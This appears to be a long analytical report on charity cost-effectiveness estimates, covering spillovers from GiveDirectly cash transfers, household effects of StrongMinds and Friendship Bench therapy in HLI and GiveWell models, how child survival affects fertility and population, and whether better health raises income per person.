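GiveWell also applies the discount because the researchers couldn't observe goods brought in from outside the area, which raise spending without raising local output. This justifies only a small part of the discount. Egger and colleagues estimate that imports could bring the spending multiplier as low as 2.05, but no lower, and the multiplier based on incomes, which imports don't inflate, is 2.47.

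The conflict with earlier studies is also weaker than it looks. The first Kenyan trial compared villages so close together that cash probably affected both groups, and it surveyed only households with thatched roofs. Özler, in the World Bank's *Who benefits from the indirect effects of cash transfer programs?*, points out that in the newer experiment, thatched-roof households that received no cash gained only about $21 a year, while better-off neighbours gained $412. Both experiments could therefore be right, with the poor losing slightly and shopkeepers gaining a lot. This doesn't explain the 12% loss among ineligible households in Rwanda, but that trial was too small to provide much evidence about spillovers.

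GiveWell's 20% discount for better-off neighbours is based on the same split. The discount may be too large, because households with and without thatched roofs differed far more in wealth than in consumption. In villages without transfers, households with thatched roofs consumed about $2,490 a year and those without consumed about $2,560. GiveWell's unit of value depends on consumption, so an extra dollar is worth only about 3% less to households without thatched roofs. The discount makes more sense if the gains went mainly to the richest of these households, and the reanalysis found some noisy evidence that they did.

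It is harder to judge whether the Kenyan result applies elsewhere. Siaya has unusually good roads, with 98% of rural people living within 2 km of an all-season road, compared with 55% in Rwanda and 23% in Malawi. In the Philippines, a government cash programme raised the price of foods such as eggs and fish by 6 to 8% in the most remote villages with many recipients, and stunting among children there rose by 11 percentage points. But a model built by the Kenyan researchers predicts larger multipliers in remote places, because businesses there have more idle time. It also predicts that the multiplier stays about the same as transfers grow, but only if workers move easily from farming into other jobs. Without that movement, a transfer worth 60% of local output would raise prices by 24% and have a multiplier of only 1.1.

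One step in GiveWell's calculation may understate the spillover. The multiplier measures gains per dollar transferred, but GiveWell applies it to the recipients' consumption gains, which it estimates at only 74 cents per dollar transferred in the first two years. If the multiplier is taken at face value, the neighbours' gains over that period would be nearer 240% than 180% of the recipients'.

The economists GiveWell consulted also disagreed. Dennis Egger thought its discounts were somewhat cautious, while Özler thought some were slightly too generous. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for spillovers in Rwanda is 338 to 5,673 units, which would put cash at 2.3 to 3.9 times the old estimate. The evidence for a positive effect on neighbours is much stronger than the evidence for the specific figure of 63%.

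### Below the bar, but closer

The programme was between 2.6 and 3.8 times as cost-effective as GiveWell had previously estimated, depending on which of the five countries it ran in. In 2024 GiveWell required its top charities to reach 8 times the old estimate and other programmes to reach 10 times, so cash did not qualify. Accepting the Kenyan spillovers in full would have raised the programme only to between 4 and 6 times the old estimate.

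The gap has since narrowed because the bar has fallen. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2025) still puts cash at 3 to 4 times the benchmark, below the bar of 6 times for programmes that raise incomes. GiveWell is funding trials of new versions that might reach that bar. Uncertainty about the size of spillovers now matters more to the decision. Cash in Rwanda would reach about 8 times the benchmark if the Kenyan spillovers applied in full and recipients' gains lasted as long as unpublished data suggest. GiveWell (2025) lists spillovers among its main uncertainties, and in December 2024 it recommended $491,700 for data collection in a Malawian trial that will measure the programme's effect on the whole local economy.

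### If cash has spillovers, other programmes may too

GiveWell counts neighbours' gains when it evaluates cash transfers, but not when it evaluates health programmes that raise incomes. A person who earns more because they had less malaria as a child also buys things from other people. When a reader raised this in November 2024, a GiveWell staff member replied that spillovers from health programmes were probably smaller, because cash reaches whole villages at once while the income gains from malaria prevention are small and spread across the population. This is a plausible reason to use a smaller number for health programmes, but not to use zero, as GiveWell does in its models.

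Leaving out spillovers has a limited effect on the estimate for nets. Later income makes up about a third of their modelled benefits in Uganda, so adding spillovers worth 63% of that income would raise the estimate by a fifth, from 15.5 to about 18.6 times cash. Nets would still be far ahead of GiveDirectly's programme, and the true increase is probably smaller.

The omission matters more for programmes whose main purpose is to raise incomes, which GiveWell has had a separate team to evaluate since September 2025. A programme rated at 4 times the benchmark would rise to about 6.5, above the current bar, if recipients' neighbours gained as much as GiveWell assumes they do from cash. But neighbours could also lose out. Cash transfers bring in money from outside, whereas a job that a programme helps someone find might otherwise have gone to a neighbour. GiveWell said in 2024 that it planned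 to look into spillovers from other programmes, and its report on cash, updated in October 2025, still lists the question as unresolved.

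## Does treating one person's depression help the rest of the household?

Treating one person's depression can also help the people they live with. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) estimated that over 70% of the benefit of StrongMinds, a therapy charity, went to household members who had no therapy. HLI has since cut its estimate of each member's gain by more than two thirds.

HLI ranks charities by how many WELLBYs they produce for each $1,000. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. StrongMinds treats depressed people, mostly women, in Uganda and Zambia. Community health workers lead groups through six weekly sessions on the relationships behind the members' distress. Friendship Bench, in Zimbabwe, offers one-to-one counselling in which a health worker helps the client choose a problem and plan how to solve it.

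### The household formula

HLI first estimates R, the recipient's own benefit, from how much therapy improves mental health and how quickly the improvement fades. If s is the household spillover ratio and n is the number of other people in the household, then

total benefit = R(1 + s × n).

Suppose a woman who gains R from therapy lives with five other people, and each of them gains a fraction s of what she does. If s is 50%, the household's total gain is 3.5R, and 71% of it goes to the people who had no therapy. If s is 16%, the total is 1.8R and their share is 44%. With n other people in the household, their combined gain equals hers when s is 1/n, or 20% here, so even a modest ratio matters.

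The formula assumes that a husband, a baby and a grandmother all gain equally, and that their gains fade as fast as the patient's. HLI has never had enough data to test either assumption properly. But there are good reasons to expect some effect. A parent who recovers is easier to live with, may earn more and may look after the children better. In a Pakistani trial that HLI cites, depressed mothers who received therapy played with their children more, and the children were more likely to be fully immunised.

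### The 2022 estimates

Happier Lives Institute's *Happiness for the whole family* (2022) estimated s at 53% for therapy (95% interval: 11 to 108%) and 86% for cash transfers (43 to 154%). The cash estimate came from eight studies with about 36,000 participants. Families plausibly share most of the gain from cash, since GiveDirectly's recipients in Kenya reported spending 56% of the money on improving their homes.

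HLI added household effects because critics had complained that leaving them out favoured therapy. Adding them multiplied StrongMinds' benefit by 3.6 and the benefit of GiveDirectly's cash transfers by 4.4, so StrongMinds' advantage over cash fell from about 12 times to 9.

The therapy figure came from only three studies, with 410 participants in all and none from StrongMinds:

- In Uganda, Mutamba and colleagues (2018) studied group therapy for people caring for children with nodding syndrome, a neurological illness that causes seizures. They did not assign the therapy at random.
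- In the United States, Swartz and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with depressed mothers whose children had psychiatric illnesses.
- In Australia, Kemp and colleagues (2009) treated children who were traumatised by road accidents, and measured their parents' distress.

Each study measured one other member of the household. On average, recipients improved by 0.66 standard deviations and household members by 0.35, or 53% as much. The estimate for household members was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

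### Snowden's objections

In *Why I don’t agree with HLI’s estimate of household spillovers from therapy*, James Snowden (2023) objected that two of the three therapies were meant to help the children whose gains HLI counted as spillovers. The Ugandan sessions included material on nodding syndrome, and the American ones taught mothers to manage their relationships with their ill children. StrongMinds also works on relationships, but doesn't focus on mothers' relationships with ill children. Snowden conceded that the Ugandan comparison group may have had similar training in caring for the children. He worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, but wrote the critique in a personal capacity.

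He also objected that the studies had measured the person most likely to benefit. Ugandan caregivers with several affected children chose one of the most affected, and HLI then applied that child's gain to about five people. If one child gains 53% as much as the recipient and four other people each gain 10% as much, the average is 19% rather than 53%.

The third objection revealed that HLI had mistakenly recorded an improvement among the Australian parents. On the questionnaire HLI used, parents of treated children had got worse compared with parents of children on the waiting list. Snowden doubted that the therapy had harmed them, because the study was tiny and another questionnaire suggested an improvement. Correcting the sign lowered s from 53% to 38% and StrongMinds' advantage over cash from 9.5 to 7.5 times.

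Snowden's own guess for s for therapy was 5 to 25%, which he called speculative. If the 86% for cash is right, his guess would put StrongMinds at 3 to 6 times cash. The figure for cash matters as much as the one for therapy. With s at 38% for therapy and 43% for cash, the bottom of HLI's interval for cash, StrongMinds would be back at about 12 times cash.

Joel McGuire, who led HLI's work on the question, admitted the mistake and called the other criticisms "pretty reasonable". He had looked at studies that follow families over time, which suggested a ratio of about 20%. He still leaned towards a higher number because mothers' mental health seems especially important for children, and people in small, crowded homes spend more time together.

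In 2022, HLI had already asked ten people what they expected the ratios to be, and some of the guesses were sceptical. Snowden and Alex Cohen, both described as GiveWell researchers, gave an average of 23% for therapy, which is still higher than the 16% HLI uses now. HLI advised strongly against using the survey's answers, partly because the respondents seemed too confident for such a new question.

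### How much of GiveWell's disagreement was about households?

In March 2023, GiveWell estimated that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grants, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. GiveWell accepted HLI's estimate of the initial effect on recipients but changed most of the other inputs.

| Input | HLI | GiveWell | HLI's figure divided by GiveWell's |
|---|---|---|---|
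| Recipient's benefit, in standard deviations × years | 1.7 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Household multiplier, 1 + s × n | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.4 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 | 1.6 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 | 4.5 |

GiveWell's lower cost figure favoured StrongMinds, while the other three changes counted against it. GiveWell's household multiplier was lower almost entirely because it set s at 15% instead of 53%. The largest change was to the recipient's own benefit. GiveWell took off 20% because people may tell interviewers what they want to hear, 15% because journals favour positive results, 25% because large programmes tend to work less well than trials, and another 20% because it doubted that a few weeks of group therapy would help for years.

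Spillovers therefore explain a large part of the gap. But even if GiveWell had accepted the original 53% spillover estimate and kept its other inputs, it would have rated StrongMinds about half as cost-effective as its own grants.

Using the corrected ratio of 38%, McGuire instead attributed 34% of the gap to s and 34% to the conversion from depression scores to life satisfaction. Because the adjustments multiply together, each one's share depends on the order in which they are applied. GiveWell's conversion lowers the estimate by 28%, whereas its household figures lower it by about 42%, so an equal split understates the importance of households.

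McGuire was open to many of GiveWell's discounts but thought most of them were too large. For instance, GiveWell had assumed that life satisfaction varies less among depressed people, which would make a given improvement worth fewer points. In four datasets, he found that it varied slightly more. He thought the existing evidence could not settle the question of spillovers.

GiveWell was also uneasy that HLI valued treating one woman at 13 WELLBYs, mostly for her family, but valued the grief a family avoids when a death is averted at only 7. This comparison is a useful check because both figures measure effects on households, although the grief estimate is uncertain too.

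The comparison with GiveWell's grants also depends on how bad death is. GiveWell counted all the years of life a person would lose and treated a life satisfaction of 0.5 out of 10 as no better than being dead. On those assumptions, its marginal grants produce 70 WELLBYs per $1,000. Under McGuire's own views about death, HLI's estimate for bednets would fall from 81 WELLBYs per $1,000 to 29. That is less than half of his estimate for StrongMinds at the time, which was 62, but still above GiveWell's estimate for StrongMinds, which was 17.

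### From 38% to 16%

By the end of 2023, HLI had lowered s to 16%, and its estimate for StrongMinds had fallen from 10.5 WELLBYs per person treated to 2.15. With the same household size, the lower ratio alone would have reduced the estimate to about 6.6. The rest of the fall came mainly from a 36% discount for publication bias and a prediction that StrongMinds works less well than the average therapy programme. The estimate per $1,000 fell less, from 62 WELLBYs to 30, because the cost per person had also fallen, from $170 to $63.

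McGuire, Dupret and colleagues (2024), in *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench*, explain how HLI reached its current figure of 16%. They found three more therapy programmes with data on household members, bringing the total to six.

| Country | People treated | People measured at home | Sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Children after road accidents | Parents | 24 pairs | −212% |
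| Uganda | Caregivers of ill children | Children | 142 pairs | 26% |
| United States | Depressed mothers | Children | 46 pairs | 129% |
| Sierra Leone | Distressed young people | Caregivers | 436 and 204 people | 1,936% |
| Ghana | Poor rural adults | Spouses | 7,330 people | 8% |
| Jordan | Syrian refugee parents | Children | 357 pairs | 17% |

The figure for Sierra Leone is so large because the calculation divides by the young people's own improvement, which was close to zero. HLI partly avoids this problem by averaging the effects across studies before dividing. With all six programmes included, s is 58%. Leaving out one programme at a time gives values between 34% and 90%.

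Half of the authors preferred to use only Ghana and Jordan, which gives 12%. Apart from Sierra Leone, these are the two largest randomised trials of the six, and both took place in poorer countries. But HLI dropped Sierra Leone and the United States partly because their results looked implausible, with household members gaining more than the people treated. Excluding studies for their results can bias an average, even when the results are hard to believe. Another problem is that therapy improved recipients in the two remaining trials by only 0.12 standard deviations. The Ghanaian programme did not select people for depression, so many participants may have had little to recover from, which would leave little benefit for their households.

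The other half of the team estimated each relationship separately. They used the 8% from Ghana for spouses. For children they turned to studies that follow families over time, in which a parent's mental health predicted a child's about four times as strongly as it predicted a spouse's. Four times 8% is about 30%. Children make up 58% of the other people in a typical household, so

0.42 × 8% + 0.58 × 30% ≈ 21%.

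HLI took the midpoint of the two estimates, about 16%. The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on the Ghanaian spouses. The figure for children is a multiple of the figure for spouses, so if the true effect on spouses were 4% instead of 8%, the second method would give about 10% instead of 21%. The 8% for spouses is an average of two results that point in opposite directions. The spouses of people who had therapy were a little more satisfied with life (0.06 standard deviations), but no less depressed (−0.03). HLI rates the quality of its evidence on spillovers as "very low", and its simulations let s vary from 0 to 50%.

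### What the lower ratio does to the results

In the November 2024 report, HLI puts StrongMinds at 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 and Friendship Bench at 49, compared with 7.55 for GiveDirectly.

| | StrongMinds | Friendship Bench |
|---|---|---|
| WELLBYs per person treated, including the household | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Cost per person treated | $44.56 | $16.50 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 40 | 49 |
| Multiple of cash | 5.3 | 6.4 |

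The 1.80 WELLBYs for StrongMinds match GiveWell's best guess from 2023, and the two organisations' household ratios are almost the same, at 16% and 15%. HLI's result per $1,000 is more than twice GiveWell's old figure because the cost of treating one person has fallen from $105 in GiveWell's estimate to about $45 now. Some of that saving may come from offering fewer sessions, though StrongMinds told HLI that it found little loss of benefit in its own tests.

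If a recipient lives with four other people, lowering s from 16% to zero would reduce StrongMinds from 40 to about 24 WELLBYs per $1,000, still three times the figure for cash. Returning s to 53% would raise it to about 76. HLI's conclusion that therapy beats cash therefore no longer depends on the household ratio, but does depend on whether the therapy works for the people who attend.

The only randomised trial of a StrongMinds programme, by Baird and colleagues (2024), found very small effects among adolescent girls in Uganda. If HLI relied on that trial alone, it would estimate that StrongMinds produces about 7 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than cash transfers. HLI gives the trial a weight of 20% because StrongMinds mainly treats adults, a partner organisation ran the sessions with inexperienced young facilitators, and 44% of the girls never attended. The main doubt about Friendship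 Bench is attendance, since clients attend an average of 1.12 of six possible sessions. HLI discounts its estimate heavily for this, and its harshest adjustment would cut the estimate from 49 to 23 WELLBYs per $1,000.

Two anonymous evaluators reviewed the report for the Unjournal, which organises public peer review of research on global priorities. HLI calls the review very positive, but its reply, McGuire, Dupret and colleagues' *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2025), has a long section on disagreements with the second evaluator. The reply also discusses how much such an analysis has to rely on subjective choices.

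### Better ways to measure the household

A trial in Neno District, Malawi, is closer to what HLI needs than the Ghanaian one, because all the patients have major depression. *Stepped care for depression at integrated chronic care centers (IC3) in Malawi* (McBain, Mwale and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, in which clinics begin to offer depression care at different, randomly chosen times. The researchers also surveyed 236 adults who live with the patients. *Depressive disorder at the household level* reports that 19% of these adults screened positive for depression, and 68% had felt down, depressed or hopeless in the previous two weeks. Many of them could therefore benefit if a relative's recovery lifts their mood. But the survey covered only adults, and HLI's method assumes that children gain the most.

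*Can an Evidence-Based Mental Health Intervention Indirectly Benefit Caregivers and Peers* (2025), a study in Sierra Leone, also covers effects on participants' friends, whom HLI's formula leaves out.

Other health programmes probably have household effects too. *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families*, a 2026 review, reports that serious illness raises anxiety and depression among relatives who are not carers, and that treating people for smoking or alcohol problems helps their partners. GiveWell acknowledged in 2023 that counting such effects might make operations for cataracts, fistula and clubfoot look better, as well as therapy. HLI's ratios for therapy and cash differ by a factor of five, so evaluators can't assume the same household effect for every programme.

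Collecting better data need not be expensive. McGuire suggests that trials interview one randomly chosen member of each household as well as the person treated. Snowden found that the early studies measured the child most likely to benefit, and choosing at random would avoid this problem.

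## Does saving children's lives make the population larger?

When a child survives, the parents may go on to have fewer other children. Saving lives would then add fewer people than the number saved, and could even make the population smaller. ConservationBytes' *Keeping babies alive will lower population growth* (2023) makes this stronger claim, as did Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician known for his talks on global statistics. Most studies that follow individual families suggest a smaller effect, with parents having roughly half a birth fewer for each young child who survives.

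The replacement ratio, r, is the number of births averted for each child death averted. Each death averted then adds

1 − r

people in the first generation. If r is 0, parents have just as many children as before and the population grows by one. If r is 1, its size stays the same. Rosling's claim requires an r above 1.

### Why a death can lead to a birth

Parents who want a certain number of children may have another when one dies. They may also have extra children in advance because they expect some to die. Parents who depend on their children in old age may have many extra, so better survival could in theory prevent more than one birth per life saved.

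Some of the fertility response to a child's death is biological. Breastfeeding delays the return of fertility, so a mother whose baby dies can conceive again sooner, whether or not she means to. In Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, the median gap before the next birth was 17 months if the baby died and 37 months if it survived (van Soest and Saha, 2018, *Relationships between infant mortality, birth spacing and fertility in Matlab, Bangladesh*).

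Better maternal health has the opposite effect. Malaria causes miscarriages and stillbirths, so a programme that protects women as well as children can add births and lower r, perhaps below zero.

### Why simple correlations mislead

In the early 1950s the average woman in a developing country had 6.1 children, of whom 1.8 died before age 15. By the late 2000s she had 2.7, of whom 0.2 died. These figures come from David Roodman's *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014), a review that GiveWell commissioned because people kept asking whether bednets lead to overpopulation. Births per woman fell by 3.4 and child deaths by about 1.6, so if the fall in deaths had caused the whole fall in births, each life saved would have prevented about two births.

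Part of this correlation arises because women who have fewer children have fewer who can die. If the risk of death had stayed at its 1950s level of 29%, the fall in births alone would have cut deaths per woman from 1.8 to 0.8, which is more than half of the actual drop. Having fewer children also makes each one safer, because babies born soon after a sibling die more often and large families have less food and attention for each child.

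Other changes, including girls' schooling, higher incomes and better government, lowered both births and deaths. Contraception also affects birth rates. Between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, births per woman fell from 7.6 to 5.0 in Kenya, which had adopted a population policy early, but only from 7.1 to 6.7 in neighbouring Uganda.

Roodman reviews a study of 8,000 women in Matlab that gives an idea of how strong these other links are. A woman was almost ten times as likely to conceive in a given month if one of her children died in the year after that pregnancy. The later death can't have caused the pregnancy, so either the pregnancy put the child at risk or something else, such as poverty, made both more likely.

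### What Roodman found

Roodman found no randomised experiment on the question. The table gives the results that he could convert into births averted per death averted.

| Type of evidence | Setting | Births averted per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between countries | 80 developing countries, 1972–89 | 5 |
| | 138 developing countries, 1960–2004 | 2 |
| | 85 countries, 1960–2000 | 3 |
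| Countries followed over time | 70 countries, 1870–2000 | 2 to 4 |
| | 20 mostly rich countries, 1900–1999 | 0.8 |
| Sudden changes in health | Malaria eradication in Sri Lanka, 1940s | below 0 |
| | First antibiotics in the United States, 1930s | 0, for mothers' and infants' deaths combined |
| Families followed over time | Uttar Pradesh, India, 1963–99 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| | Northern Ghana, 1993–2003 | 0 |

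Comparisons between countries give the highest estimates and are the least reliable. Their results are close to the raw correlation, and few parents would have five more children because one had died. The figure of 2 comes from Conley, McCord and Sachs, who tried to isolate the causal effect with an index of how well a country's climate and terrain suit malaria. Family size can't change the temperature or the altitude, which rules out reverse causation. But the countries best suited to malaria are also among the poorest, and they may have high birth rates for reasons other than child deaths.

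In a later paper, *Malaria ecology, child mortality & fertility* (2017), the same researchers, McCord, Conley and Sachs, use changes in malaria conditions over time, which is a better test than comparing countries with different histories. They still find that worse malaria leads to more births, and argue that this is mostly because more children die.

The Indian study, by Bhalotra and van Soest, is the most informative for places where fertility is high but falling. In their model of about 30,000 births in 7,300 households, each death could affect the timing and likelihood of the next birth, and each gap between births could affect the next baby's chance of survival. When they simulated the same families, women averaged 4.13 children with all these links in place and 3.99 with none. Roodman divides the difference by the 0.26 newborn deaths per family and gets 0.52 extra births per newborn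 death. Counting only the births that followed a death in the same family gives 0.37. Both figures may be too high because the divisor includes only deaths in the first month. If families that lose newborns also tend to lose older children, the true ratio could be half as large.

Roodman concludes that r is close to 1 where couples already plan for about two children, and more likely 0.33 to 0.5 in places such as Niger and Mali, where few couples limit births. He reasons that parents aiming for two children will replace one who dies, whereas parents who already have as many children as they can are able to respond only through the biological effect of breastfeeding.

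The evidence for the upper figure is thin. It is mainly the 0.8 from 20 mostly rich countries, which covers deaths at all ages. That figure describes what tends to follow a fall in mortality but does not establish the cause. Older family studies that Roodman lists but did not examine mostly give ratios between 0.2 and 0.6. One from Brazil fits the theory well, with the ratio rising from 0.44 among women with no schooling to 0.98 among those with five years or more. Another found a ratio of only about 0.2 in the United States in the late 1960s, where contraception was widely available.

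The lower figure is also uncertain. The Ghanaian result suggests an r of zero in an area where couples had barely begun to limit births, though it comes from an unfinished three-page paper. Roodman's review gives good reason to reject an r well above 1, but it leaves a wide range of lower values possible.

### Evidence since the review

Van Soest and Saha applied the Indian method to better data from Matlab, where health workers recorded births and deaths as they happened from 1982 to 2005. They found an r of 0.54 in villages with ordinary government services and 0.42 in villages with extensive health and family planning services. On Roodman's theory, r should be higher where couples have more control over births, but here it was lower. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the difference is modest and the villages differed in many ways. The results do suggest that r can stay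 near 0.5 even when families are fairly small, since mothers in the two areas had 2.7 and 2.4 recorded births on average, although some had not finished having children.

Family studies like these mostly detect what parents do after losing a child. They can miss couples who have fewer children because they see other people's children surviving. In *Women's Fertility and Labor Market Responses to a Health Innovation*, Bhalotra, Venkataramani and Walther (2023) study a medical advance in the United States that sharply reduced child deaths. Women then started families later and had fewer children. An earlier version, *Fertility and Labor Market Responses to Reductions in Mortality*, adds that more women had no children at all. A woman who never has a child can't be replacing one, so family studies would miss this response entirely. The researchers argue that women can wait longer to start a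 family when children are more likely to survive.

Other evidence for the insurance effect is mixed. Two studies of the HIV epidemic in Africa, both in Roodman's review, found that uninfected women had about as many children where the virus was common as where it was rare. Van Soest and Saha also saw little sign of insurance births in Matlab. But *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior* reports that people who experienced at least one close death after marrying had 0.20 more children on average (95% interval: 0.04 to 0.36), while deaths during childhood or adolescence made no clear difference.

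*The impact of child mortality on fertility in South Africa* (Bidzha, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) tracks the country's nine provinces from 2001 to 2016. Fertility fell as fewer young children died, but rose as more people received HIV treatment. Nine provinces are too few to give a precise ratio, but these associations suggest that r depends on whom a programme treats as well as where it works.

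Historical counts of surviving children don't show whether saving children's lives makes the population larger. Malani and Jacob (2024), in *A New Measure of Surviving Children*, find that the number of surviving children per woman stayed remarkably constant in Europe even as birth and death rates fell. An r of 1 would produce this pattern, but so would schooling and contraception if they happened to reduce births as fast as deaths fell. In developing countries, by Roodman's figures, the number fell from 4.3 to 2.5 between the early 1950s and the late 2000s.

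### Bednets may add births at first

The most relevant study for GiveWell's largest programme is *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility* (2020), by Wilde, Apouey and colleagues. They combined the birth histories of about 833,000 women in 35 African countries with maps of malaria and net use. They tested whether births and deaths changed more where net use rose further and malaria had been more common. They estimate that a typical campaign lowered the risk of dying before age five from 10.5% to 9.3%.

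The fertility rate, meaning the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life, also rose, by 0.71 from a base of 5.12. The risk of death fell by 1.2 percentage points, which across 5.12 births averts about 0.06 deaths per woman. There were therefore nearly 12 additional births for every death averted.

Births rose for one to three years after a campaign began and then fell below their earlier level. Women may have had children sooner rather than having more of them, since they also reported wanting fewer additional children and using more contraception. A simpler before-and-after analysis gave much smaller changes, with 0.23 more births for women with a primary education and 0.20 fewer for those without.

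Parents' reactions to child survival probably do not explain the increase. Child deaths fell most among children whose mothers had no primary education, but births rose most among women who had one. A more likely cause is that women were healthier and more sexually active. The Sri Lankan study in Roodman's review also supports this explanation. After the country almost eliminated malaria in the late 1940s, births rose in the areas where malaria had been worst. The clearest increase was in first births, which malaria in pregnancy threatens most.

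If even a twentieth of the initial rise were permanent, it would add about 0.6 births per death averted, enough to cancel an r of 0.5. Nobody will know whether any of the rise is permanent until the women in the study have finished having children.

The value of r may also be lower for nets than in the family studies because nets tend to prevent deaths at older ages. The Indian and Bangladeshi ratios describe deaths in the first month and the first year, when the end of breastfeeding strongly affects the chance of conceiving. In the study of 8,000 Matlab women, the death of a newborn multiplied the monthly chance of conceiving by about 60, and the death of an older child by about 6. Wilde and colleagues found that nets mainly prevented deaths between the first and third birthdays.

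### From 100 deaths averted to the next generation

Suppose a programme averts the deaths of 100 young children, who all live to have families of their own. If women in their generation have an average of k children who survive, and half the generation is female, each person accounts for k/2 people in the next one. The number of extra people in that next generation is therefore

100 × (1 − r) × k/2.

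The table uses two of Roodman's averages for developing countries as values of k: 2.5 for the late 2000s and 4.3 for the early 1950s.

| r | Births averted | Extra people, first generation | Extra people, next generation (k = 2.5) | Extra people, next generation (k = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 33 | 67 | 84 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 63 | 108 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an r of 1, saving a life leaves the population the same size in both generations, though made up of different people. With a lower r, the first-generation effect grows in the next generation if women have more than two surviving children and shrinks if they have fewer, so the next generation's family size matters about as much as r does. Saving a life adds more people where families are large, both because r tends to be low there and because k is high. If fertility falls before the saved children grow up, as Roodman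 expects even in Niger and Mali, the second-generation effect will be smaller.

The formula slightly understates growth, because some of the children whose births were averted would have died young anyway. If one child in ten dies young, 50 averted births reduce the number of survivors by only 45, and r would have to be about 1.1 to keep the population constant.

If $1 million spent on nets in Uganda averts 294 deaths of children under five, as estimated earlier, then an r between 0.33 and 0.5 means about 150 to 200 extra people in the first generation. These figures exclude any births that the nets add by improving women's health.

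### Does a birth that never happens count as a loss?

For a donor who counts only people who already exist, the direct value of saving 100 children does not depend on the replacement ratio, r, because children who are never born do not exist to lose anything. The ratio still matters to this donor, but only through its effects on others, such as parents spared another pregnancy or neighbours whose incomes depend on the size of the population.

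Someone who thinks it is good to create a happy life has to subtract the births that do not happen. If such a birth counts for a fraction b of a child's death, the value of averting one death, looking only at the first generation, falls from 1 to

1 − r × b.

If b is 1 and r is 0.5, saving a child is worth half as much as it is to the first donor. If r is also 1, the only value of saving a child is in preventing grief and illness.

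GiveWell left this entry blank in its model of nets, but the model's other figures can be used to estimate how much it could matter. In the 2023 estimate for Uganda, deaths of children under five made up 59% of the modelled benefits. If each averted birth cancelled one averted death, the final result of 15.5 times cash would fall to 12.5 with an r of 0.33, 10.9 with an r of 0.5 and 6.4 with an r of 1. Only the last is below the 8 times cash that GiveWell required of nets a year later. In *David Roodman's draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection*, GiveWell said in 2014 that the question had limited relevance to which charities it recommended. That still looks right for nets in Uganda, but a donor who counts averted births this way might reject a similar programme in a country where couples have two children and replace any they lose.

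A donor who values new lives has no obvious reason to count only the first generation, and counting later ones can turn the deduction into a bonus. With an r of 0.5 and a k of 2.5, saving 100 children adds 50 people in their own generation and 63 in the next, or 113 in total. This donor would value the programme slightly more than someone who counts only the 100 children, provided the extra lives are good and do not make other people's lives worse.

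## Does better health make poor countries richer?

A child who avoids malaria may earn more as an adult. But less malaria may not raise a country's income per person, because better health also keeps more people alive to share the country's land, buildings and machines. GiveWell's model of bed nets includes the extra earnings but not the effect of sharing these resources among more people.

### Healthier workers in a poorer country

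Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce. A simplified version is

Y = (hN)ᵃ × Kᵇ × Lᶜ.

Y is total output, N is the number of workers, h is how productive each one is, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive economy they are the shares of income that go to workers (a), owners of capital (b) and landowners (c).

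Suppose better health makes every worker 10% more productive and the population 30% larger. Effective labour, hN, rises by 43%, but the amount of land stays the same and capital takes decades to accumulate. The table shows how income per person changes if owners of capital receive 30% of income.

| | Land earns 10%, workers 60% | Land earns 30%, workers 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital has not grown | −5% | −11% |
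| Capital has grown as fast as output | +5% | −6% |

The right-hand column is closer to a country where most people farm. In all four cases, a healthy worker earns 10% more than a sickly one in the same country. A study that compares healthy and sickly workers will therefore find that health raises income, even where income per person has fallen.

If health improved without saving any lives, the population (N) would stay the same and income per person would rise in every case. A health programme's effect on income per person therefore depends on how much it raises productivity compared with how much it increases the population.

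### The medical advances of the 1940s

Starting in the 1940s, penicillin, streptomycin, the insecticide DDT and international health campaigns spread around the world. Life expectancy in some poor countries rose from about 40 years to over 60. Acemoglu and Johnson used this episode to test whether better health raises national income.

Poor countries are unhealthy for many reasons, some of which also keep them poor, so simply comparing countries would mislead. The researchers needed an instrument, a variable that changes health and affects income only through health. For each of 47 countries, they added up the 1940 death rates from 15 infectious diseases. When a worldwide breakthrough against a disease arrived, they set its death rate to zero in every country at once, whether or not the country had controlled it. This total, which they call predicted mortality, fell most where death rates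 from these diseases had been highest, and nothing a government did after 1940 could affect it.

Average life expectancy rose by 17 years between 1940 and 1980, and the fall in predicted mortality accounts for about 10.5 of those years. Countries where predicted mortality fell more after 1940 had not seen faster growth in life expectancy, population or output between 1900 and 1940, which suggests that the breakthroughs caused the later change in health.

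| Effect of 1% higher life expectancy | 1940–1980 | 1940–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +1.67% | +1.96% |
| Total output | +0.32% | +0.42% |
| Income per person | −1.32% | −1.51% |

A rise in life expectancy from 40 to 60 years multiplies it by 1.5. If each 1% adds 1.7 to 2% to the population, the population ends up between

1.5^1.7 ≈ 2.0 and 1.5^2 = 2.25

times as large as it would otherwise have been. Births rose along with survival, so smaller families did not make up for the lives saved. Total output rises by only 14 to 19%, and income per person ends up 41 to 46% lower than it would have been. It could still be higher than in 1940, because incomes were growing for other reasons. Acemoglu and Johnson do not conclude that the health campaigns were a mistake. They think the campaigns greatly improved people's lives without raising output per person.

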